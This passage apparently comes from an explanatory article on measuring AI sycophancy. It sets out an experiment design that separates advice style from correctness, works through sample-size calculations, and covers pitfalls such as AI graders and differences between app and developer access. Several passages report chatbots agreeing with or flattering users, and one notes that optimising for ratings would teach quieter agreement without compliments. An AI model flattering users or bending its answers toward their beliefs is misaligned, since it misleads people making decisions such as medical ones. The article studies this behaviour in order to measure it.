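Ratings are useful because they show whether people felt respected and would come back, and an assistant can't help people who avoid it. Ratings can also detect crude flattery. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people became sceptical when a chatbot both adopted their opinions and complimented them. When it adopted their opinions without the compliments, many found it more authentic. A company that relied on ratings would therefore learn to make its chatbot agree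 with users without complimenting them.

A rating, such as a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, shows whether advice was right only if the person can check the advice before rating it. People can do this with a spreadsheet formula but not with a recommendation about surgery.

### A design that separates style from error

An experiment that measures how a style affects decisions has to vary the style and the correctness of the advice independently. Six groups each receive either correct or wrong advice in a plain, agreeable or overconfident style, and a seventh group decides without AI. In this invented example, 60% of people decide correctly without AI.

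| | Plain | Agreeable | Overconfident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice | 75% | 76% | 82% |
| Wrong advice | 50% | 44% | 38% |

The error alone accounts for a 25-point drop (75 − 50). Overconfident delivery adds 7 points when the advice is correct and subtracts 12 when it is wrong, because people follow the advice more in both cases. The style's overall effect therefore depends on how often the assistant is right. If a is the share of correct advice, overconfidence helps when 7a exceeds 12(1 − a), which means a must be above 63%.

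Comparison with the seventh group, which has no AI, tests whether people should use the assistant at all. If the advice is right 45% of the time, a plain assistant leads to correct decisions in 0.45 × 75 + 0.55 × 50 = 61% of cases, slightly better than no assistant. An overconfident one leads to 58%, slightly worse. Without the seventh group, there would be no baseline for judging either figure, which was the difficulty with the Lahore trial and the dispute experiments.

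Agreeable delivery needs a careful definition because a model can agree with someone through its content as well as its tone. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy distinguishes numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which covers flattery, reassurance and tone. In this design, the versions of the advice should differ in style only by their verbal sycophancy. Experimenters can still study the numerical kind by asking participants which way they are leaning before showing them any advice. Because the experimenters assign correct or wrong advice at random, it will match some participants' leanings and contradict others', and they can compare the two groups. All versions should contain the same facts and be about equally long, since readers trust longer answers more.

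Before and after the advice, participants should also state how likely they think the treatment is to work and the lowest chance of success at which they would accept it. If only their estimate changes, the advice has changed what they believe about the treatment, while a change in the lowest chance they would accept means it has changed how much they mind the harm. Reliance rates, as in the dermatology study, can show whether people followed good advice and resisted bad advice, or followed more of both.

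The group without AI needs a comparable task. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the control group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end, while the other participants spent 12 sessions discussing personal problems with a chatbot. Any difference could come from the chatbot or from thinking about one's problems for three weeks. Having the control group write about the same problems would help separate these effects.

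### How many people it takes

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares deciding correctly in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a change from 60% to 70% correct decisions, the calculation is

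n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

Seven groups of 353 make 2,471 people. Detecting a difference of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,470 people per group. Longer studies also have to allow for dropouts. In the three-week experiment, 15.7% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete every session. At that rate, a researcher would have to recruit 419 people per group to end up with 353.

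A study can be large enough to detect a style's harm but too small to reliably detect its benefit. In the invented table, each group has 353 people. Detecting the 12-point harm from overconfident wrong advice takes about 264 per group, but detecting the 7-point benefit when the advice is right takes about 536, so the study would have only a 62% chance of finding it. The study could easily report that overconfidence harms people and never helps them, even though the benefit was real.

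For ratings, the number of people needed in each group is n = 2 × 7.84/d², where d is the difference in standard deviations. The live chat experiment in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues had a target of 800 participants, set to detect effects of 0.1 or more. By this formula, two groups of 400 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would take 1,568 people in each group. The experiment's main effects were clear anyway, but a finding of "no significant difference" on a smaller outcome would be weaker evidence against an effect than the stated target suggests.

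The number of cases matters as well as the number of people. If all 2,471 participants judged the same treatment, the result could depend on something unusual about that treatment, just as the executives' accuracy depended on one share price in one month.

### How such tests go wrong

Many of these studies use an AI model as the judge. For each measure in ELEPHANT, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time. Suppose a grader classifies 85% of answers correctly, and two models are sycophantic in 10% and 30% of their answers. The grader would report 22% and 36%, so the measured gap would be 14 points instead of 20. Mistakes that depended on style would be worse. If the grader counted any kind word as approval, for example, a warmer model would look more sycophantic even if its advice was identical. Naveed and Fain also used an AI model to grade the emails,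 and they list the lack of human judgments among their limitations.

The model tested may also differ from the one people use. A version instructed to flatter shows the effects of strong sycophancy, but in the knowledge test under pressure, the default version was right almost seven times as often. Even the default can differ between a company's app and the direct access it sells to developers. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same ELEPHANT prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to 7.56 times as high, enough to raise a rate of 50% to 88%. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern on quarrels, where it cleared both sides of blame 43% of the time in the app and 82.3% through developer access. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113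 studies of sycophancy had relied mainly on developer access, so published rates may be too low for the apps most people use. The Turkish study avoids this problem because it used the public web versions.

Most tests are also short. The policy discussions averaged 3.4 exchanges, and the simulated patients had three rounds. That may be enough to study answers, since most of those that changed under pressure in Naveed and Fain's test changed early. It is less likely to be enough to study beliefs, which can build up over weeks, or decisions that people make after thinking overnight.

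The hardest problem is that nothing important depends on a participant's choice. Paying participants helps a little. The registered plan for *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* rewards them for answering accurately, reporting their beliefs honestly and rating answers according to what they would want from an assistant. But a bonus can't reproduce the hope or fear that makes a patient want a particular answer. Nor could researchers ethically give real patients wrong advice about surgery, so the half of the design that tests wrong advice has to use invented cases. They could run the other half in a clinic by giving patients the same accurate information in a plain or a warm manner and recording what they choose.
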